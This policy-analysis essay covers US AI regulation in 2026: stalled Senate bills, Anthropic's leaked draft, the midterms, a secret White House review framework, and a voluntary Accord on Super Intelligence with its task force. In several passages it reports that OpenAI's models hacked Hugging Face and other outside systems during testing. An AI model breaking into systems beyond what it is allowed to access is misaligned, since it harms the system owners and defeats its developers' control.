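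The White House was a second obstacle. On September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," and argued that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. Johnson and Trump planned to call AI leaders to the White House, which preferred a voluntary agreement with the companies.

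Trump's hostility didn't end the Senate talks. Thune said the next day that he was still working with Klobuchar on what he considered the right approach, and Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, publicly rejected the word "hoax." But Republicans had little reason to devote floor time or political influence to a bill that their own president might veto weeks before an election. Several senators said Republicans didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15, at the height of the public alarm.

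There was also little time left for a vote, because the House was about to leave for a recess that would last until after Election Day. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he didn't expect a vote, citing the short work period and other priorities. By September 28, the only AI measure that could plausibly pass before November was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

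The three senators probably failed to introduce a bill because, as Cruz said, they had not reached an agreement. The short calendar explains why the Senate held no vote, but introducing a bill takes no floor time. A few weeks of alarm had made both parties want a bill, but they still disagreed about what it should do. The negotiators had yet to decide what the government could do to a company and what would happen to state laws, two of the most contested questions in AI policy.

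### How the companies used the opening

OpenAI, whose models had caused the alarm, was among the first to describe it as an opportunity. On September 9, the company's Chris Lehane wrote that it was a time for "meaningful action over policy perfection." He added, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." The same day, OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to pass safety legislation. Sixteen months earlier, Altman had told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that by mid-September several technology executives were asking for regulation while the president and Congress held back.

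Other companies saw the Hugging Face break-in as an argument against some of the controls that safety groups wanted. On July 27 Nvidia, Microsoft and others announced an alliance to promote open AI security tools. Hugging Face had used an open-weight Chinese model to contain the break-in, and Nvidia cited this as evidence that defenders need such models. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, also asked the administration not to restrict open-weight models.

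Politico obtained a confidential copy of a draft bill by Anthropic and published its contents on October 16. The company confirmed the draft was its own and said it had been promoting the same proposals to lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). So Anthropic, too, had prepared before the July disclosures.

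Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order the block, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report an imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

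Safety advocates objected to the draft, and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said it made him "viscerally angry," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Critics said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Charlie Bullock, one of the LawAI lawyers who had analyzed the 2025 moratorium, criticized it for not requiring evaluators to have a license. Since companies could choose and pay their own evaluators, he expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

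The critics had a point about the evaluators, since letting companies choose who examines them has caused trouble in other industries, as with credit ratings before the 2008 crash. Whether a court should have to approve a block is a harder question. Court approval protects companies from a government that uses safety as a pretext, and the administration had already shown in June that it would restrict models abruptly. But a government that must first prove imminent danger in court may act too late.

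In late October, disagreements with Anthropic reportedly put the Senate bill on hold when Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had nearly agreed on a proposal. The account comes from Punchbowl's anonymous sources, as relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted stronger disclosure rules than the senators were offering, with developers required to disclose their systems' risks publicly, but weaker enforcement, without a continuing power for the Commerce Department to seek injunctions. It is not obvious why one company's objections would stop three senators, two of whom controlled the committee and the floor. But if the report is accurate, the September impasse was less final than it looked, and the senators had settled many of their own differences within a month.

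### The midterms and the fight over an AI committee

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a November 19 letter from Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). The poll combined the two subjects, so it can't show how many of those voters were worried about losing control of AI and how many about their electricity bills.

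The result meant that in January Thune would lose control of the Senate floor and Cruz would lose the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who had been left out of the September talks, was in line to take over the committee. Any deal Klobuchar made with Cruz would have to pass in the lame-duck session or get Cantwell's support afterward. The most important AI restrictions advancing in that session were the chip export controls in the defense bill. By late November, Senate Democrats were planning their AI legislation for the new Congress.

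AI also became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer. Hickenlooper's letter asked both men for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluation of AI models, deal with cyberattacks and biological risks, and hold companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors. A senator was now pressing party leaders on loss of control, which Wasil had hesitated to emphasize in meetings with junior staffers three years earlier.

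Van Hollen published his AI plan on November 23. It included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Both measures were close to what the September coalition had asked for, though he also focused heavily on export controls and the cost of data centers.

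Democrats disagreed about which committee should do the work. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called on September 29 for a bipartisan Senate select committee, a panel created for a particular subject in addition to the chamber's permanent committees (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper backed the same idea, and Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described it as part of a debate over how to set guardrails quickly. Van Hollen preferred a joint House-Senate committee and more oversight by the existing committees. In the House, Lieu and Bill Foster had been pushing since before the election for a select committee with subpoena power, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, was reportedly open to it.

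A dedicated committee would give advocates an obvious place to take an AI bill, which they had complained of lacking since 2023. It would also give them members and staff who worked on the subject full time, and it could subpoena companies for records of incidents that the companies had so far described in their own words. But select committees often can't send bills to the floor. If this one could only investigate, a testing law would still need the approval of the Commerce Committee, and members might treat the investigation as a reason to wait. Democrats on the committees that already handled AI were likely to resist giving up jurisdiction.

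The Senate had tried a special process before, when Schumer held closed forums in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected at the time and later called it a "consequential mistake" for him to do so much of the work in private. Public hearings would make it harder for companies to shape a bill unnoticed, but openness might not have produced a law in a divided Congress.

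The prospects for AI legislation in January were better than at any time since 2023, but still uncertain. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the summer's bills, though Trahan, Lieu, Warner, Blumenthal and Klobuchar would now belong to the majority. Even with 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate. That was feasible, since Hawley and several other Republicans had shown interest in frontier AI rules. A veto would be much harder to overcome. Unless Trump changed his mind, Democrats would probably have to attach AI rules to a bill he wanted, or settle for hearings and subpoenas until 2029.

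### Did prepared proposals win?

The summer of 2026 was a fairly good test of Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready. Sponsors had full texts of the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the FRONTIER Act and the reporting bill before the incidents caused alarm, and safety groups had already studied and commented on some of them.

Preparation did help. Lieu and Moran could introduce a detailed bipartisan bill within two days, while Sanders and Khanna had to announce what they intended to write. Solender observed that the September warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals, and Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI. Advocates could recommend particular bills and criticize particular clauses, which Wasil could not do in 2023.

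But no prepared bill got a floor vote before the election. Hawley and Blumenthal had been waiting for one for about a year and were still asking. Insiders considered only one proposal viable, a draft the public had never seen. Its advantage was that the majority leader and the chair of the committee of jurisdiction had written it. Even that draft had a predecessor, which had been prepared by senators rather than safety groups.

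This suggests that a finished text is worth much less if the person controlling the schedule hasn't accepted it. By December the chip measures had both a finished text and that acceptance, and they made it into the defense bill. Safety groups had put more work into the content of their proposals than into winning over Cruz or Johnson, though no amount of work might have won over either man. Cruz did end up negotiating a power to block models, which few people would have predicted in 2024.

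Having many prepared bills may also have been a disadvantage. Each had its own sponsors, enforcement agency and position on state laws. The coalition agreed on principles but had no single bill to ask for during the few days when Congress was paying attention.

It is also too early to say the prepared proposals lost. The Oil Pollution Act became law about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and fewer than five months had passed since OpenAI's announcement. If Congress passes a law in 2027, it will matter a great deal whether the text comes from the FRONTIER Act, the coalition's demands or Anthropic's revised draft. The companies had prepared too, and Kingdon's theory gives no reason to expect that the side that cares most about safety will win.

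### Toner's warning about laws made in a crisis

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, said at an event in Washington in 2024 that Congress rarely managed to pass laws except in a crisis, and that AI would eventually cause one. She doubted that laws written as a knee-jerk reaction would be any good. Her argument is a reason to legislate early rather than wait for a disaster.

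Congress passed no frontier safety law in response to the 2026 incidents, so it never reached the stage of crisis lawmaking that Toner feared. One explanation is that the incidents weren't serious enough. Solender points out that large bipartisan laws in recent years have tended to follow crises, and his examples come from the Congress that sat after the COVID pandemic began and a mob attacked the Capitol. A break-in at a technology company is minor compared with those events. Toner could reasonably reply that her warning was about something worse.

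The proposals partly support her argument. The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test, and one of the models involved had never been released, so the power to block a model's release, the most prominent part of the Senate draft, would not by itself have prevented it. A kill switch would have helped only if someone had noticed the problem in time to use it. The most relevant measures were less dramatic ones, such as rules for a company's internal use of its models and a duty to report incidents. Both were in bills that predated the alarm.

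Kennedy's request came closest to the hasty lawmaking she described. It would have sent a new requirement for AI companies through the Senate by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, days after the idea became popular. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune worked on their draft much more slowly, for the usual reasons. They spent weeks arguing over courts, testing and state laws, and sought comments from companies and advocates. The delay gave critics time to find problems.

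Preparation therefore partly answers Toner. A bill people have criticized for months is less likely to contain a serious mistake than one staffers write in a week, and the older texts, from the fall of 2025 and June 2026, were available to anyone who wanted to act quickly. But preparation helps only if Congress uses those texts, and in September its leaders were working on a different one.

The abrupt decisions of 2026 came from the executive branch, which could act without a vote. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and withdrew them by the end of the month. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, a company sued, and policy experts warned against governing AI through improvised orders.

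## The White House's voluntary agreement with AI companies in 2026

The White House began planning to review frontier models in the spring of 2026, months before the Hugging Face break-in. Officials worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had refused to release publicly and that could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. By early May, sources at the top AI companies said they were cooperating with the administration, partly to avoid "more draconian steps," according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the government's testing center, evaluate early versions of their models (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

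Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) seems to have learned of the plan from the press. On May 11 it wrote to President Trump to commend his administration's "reported intent" to screen models before release. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued that Mythos had made voluntary, developer-led oversight inadequate.

### From 90 days to 30

The administration's draft executive order would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while technology companies wanted a limit of 14. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, and several companies planned to send executives, but he canceled the event because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks had reportedly called him to warn that the order would slow innovation (NDTV).

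Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he couldn't put the subject off indefinitely. He approved a revised order on the night of Monday, June 1, and aides drafted the final language the next morning (WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*). He signed it that day without a ceremony. An outside group would have had only a few hours to get a sentence changed, and only if it knew that Trump was considering the order again.

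The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions of the order and found only two notable differences: the signed order adds consultation with the commerce secretary and cuts the government's access to 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners," who get early access to strengthen their own defenses. Many news stories instead described the period as 30 days before the model's public release.

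The order focused mainly on cybersecurity and mostly set aside wider safety questions such as loss of control, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out. Companies could decline to take part. The Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the order but immediately asked Congress to make the review mandatory, California Insider reported.

### A framework only the companies could read

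The order left the details of the review to a separate framework. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three companies submitted joint edits. Those companies would have been the first to face the review.

The administration finished the framework by its internal deadline of August 1, eleven days after OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face. On August 4 it went over the text with several large technology companies in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to show the text to anyone else. Smaller companies and open-source developers were mostly left out.

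Officials had a security reason for keeping some of this secret. The order classifies the tests of a model's hacking abilities and the threshold that decides which models the review covers, but it doesn't classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

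Advocates had been trying to influence the framework from outside. In late July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other AI policy and safety groups asked the administration to investigate the Hugging Face incident independently and use the findings to build a clear, rules-based process on top of the June order. In August, ARI protested that the secrecy shut out Congress, independent experts and the public. It also published its own blueprint for federal oversight that month (Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*), but the administration had already finished drafting.

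### The letter of September 9

On September 9, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI organized the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The signers included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, the free-market R Street Institute, and the left-leaning groups Public Citizen and Demand Progress. R Street had promoted the moratorium on state AI laws that Demand Progress fought throughout 2025.

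The groups could sign together because their request was narrow. They asked Trump to release the review's standards, requirements and structure, and accepted that he might withhold some parts for national security. They didn't ask him to make the review mandatory or change what it tested. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) gave reasons that appealed to different members. The government would gain the power to "deny or restrict access" to new technology, which worried opponents of big government. Rules that only the largest companies had seen could help entrench those companies, which concerned consumer groups and small developers. Congress also needed the text because it was trying to write a law on the same subject.

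The groups sent copies of their letter to the leaders of both chambers, including John Thune, who was then negotiating the Senate's AI bill. They gave the letter to Semafor first. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that only a few people had seen the framework. A week earlier, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

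The administration did not publish the framework in response to the letter. It was still unreleased on October 6, when two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The letter got press coverage and may have helped prompt the senators' questions, but four weeks later its signers knew little more about the review than before.

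### The accord

In mid-September Trump was still leading the opposition to new AI rules, the Associated Press reported. On September 29 he met AI executives and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the White House and signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

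The accord covers companies' internal practices, unlike the framework, which covers what they show the government. Each company promised "robust internal controls" and an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. A board committee would then evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

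Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. He posted the text online the same day. The agreement leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law, the Associated Press reported.

Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while Sacks, who hadn't signed it, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

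### What the task force has done

A few days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

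The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met all six companies. The companies agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," as had happened in July. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

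None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so it was too early to know whether the companies would meet them. Hiring an auditor is also an easy promise to keep. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Fast and flexible, or a way to avoid a law

Speed is the best argument for the accord. Six of the most important AI companies agreed to have auditors in place within about three months of signing. California enacted a law on AI auditing the same September, but its registry of auditors isn't due until January 1, 2029, according to LaCasse. Congress had passed no law on AI auditing. A voluntary arrangement is also easy to change, which matters when the models improve every few months and nobody has much experience auditing them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering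 professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

Some people who dislike regulation also welcomed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. The Cato Institute, whose analyst had called the Center for AI Policy's model bill unconstitutional, published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). Londono called the agreement "in many ways a positive step," though he thought it left other questions unanswered. A former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation could work, but only if the government and others took part.

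The simpler of critics' two complaints was that the accord binds nobody. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. A coalition had already argued in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow."

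The agreement has nearly the same parts as the rules for financial reporting at public companies: internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Congress made those parts compulsory for public companies in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, and created a separate board to inspect the auditors. Enron had an outside auditor throughout its fraud. The AI companies will pick their own auditors, as Charlie Bullock had feared they would under Anthropic's draft bill, and no comparable body will check the auditors' work.

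"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on the companies. The administration had put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June with little warning, and a company that ignored the accord would have reason to fear something similar. This pressure could make the promises more effective than their wording suggests. But it depends on the president's mood and on which companies he likes, so he could press one developer hard and spare another that had done something worse.

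The second complaint is that the accord reduces the pressure on Congress to legislate. In the spring, the companies were indeed cooperating to avoid something harsher, and Sacks treated the accord as a sufficient answer. It also gave Johnson a reason to keep his promise not to act before the election. The accord probably made delay more comfortable for people who already wanted it, but there is little evidence that it stopped a law. The Senate talks had stalled over state laws and government powers before anyone signed, and a month later the negotiators were reportedly close to a deal. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory rules in the same month that it signed.

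The framework that the White House finished in August, which was supposed to provide the actual government testing, is harder to judge. If CAISI is finding dangerous abilities in models and developers are fixing them before release, the voluntary approach is working better than its critics think. Outsiders can't tell because they can't read the rules, and this secrecy is a serious drawback even for people who like the policy.

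### Options for groups that weren't invited

Three AI companies helped edit the framework, and six set the accord's deadlines with the task force. Press accounts of those meetings list no advocacy group among the participants. ARI had proposals to offer. It had written to the president three weeks before he signed the June order, and it had a blueprint ready in August. But it wasn't invited to the meetings, and a public letter is a weak substitute for taking part in them.

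The task force's promise to consult public interest groups gives advocates a formal channel for their proposals. In late October, while Clayton's group was still shaping the government's relationship with developers, ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The request is well chosen because auditors and officials can't monitor a risk that a company hasn't told them about. If the 120 days started with the charter, they end in mid-February 2027, which leaves other groups little time to make their own proposals.

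Advocates can also check whether the companies keep their promises. Without any special access, they can ask each company on January 1 who its auditor is, what the auditor may see and whether anyone will publish the results. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, did something similar for the safety commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. It asked Amazon for a progress statement as part of a review of every signer, but it planned to publish in February 2025, 19 months after the commitments and a few weeks after Biden left office. A check on the 2026 accord would be more useful within days of each deadline.

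The lawsuit might eventually force the government to release the framework, but such cases can take years and the government has several grounds for withholding documents. Congress has a faster way to get the text. From January, Democrats will chair the committees of both chambers, which can subpoena it and question the officials who wrote it. Staffers preparing for a hearing would need questions about the testing thresholds, the companies' joint edits and the auditors' independence. The advocates can supply those questions now, before the new chairs set their agendas.
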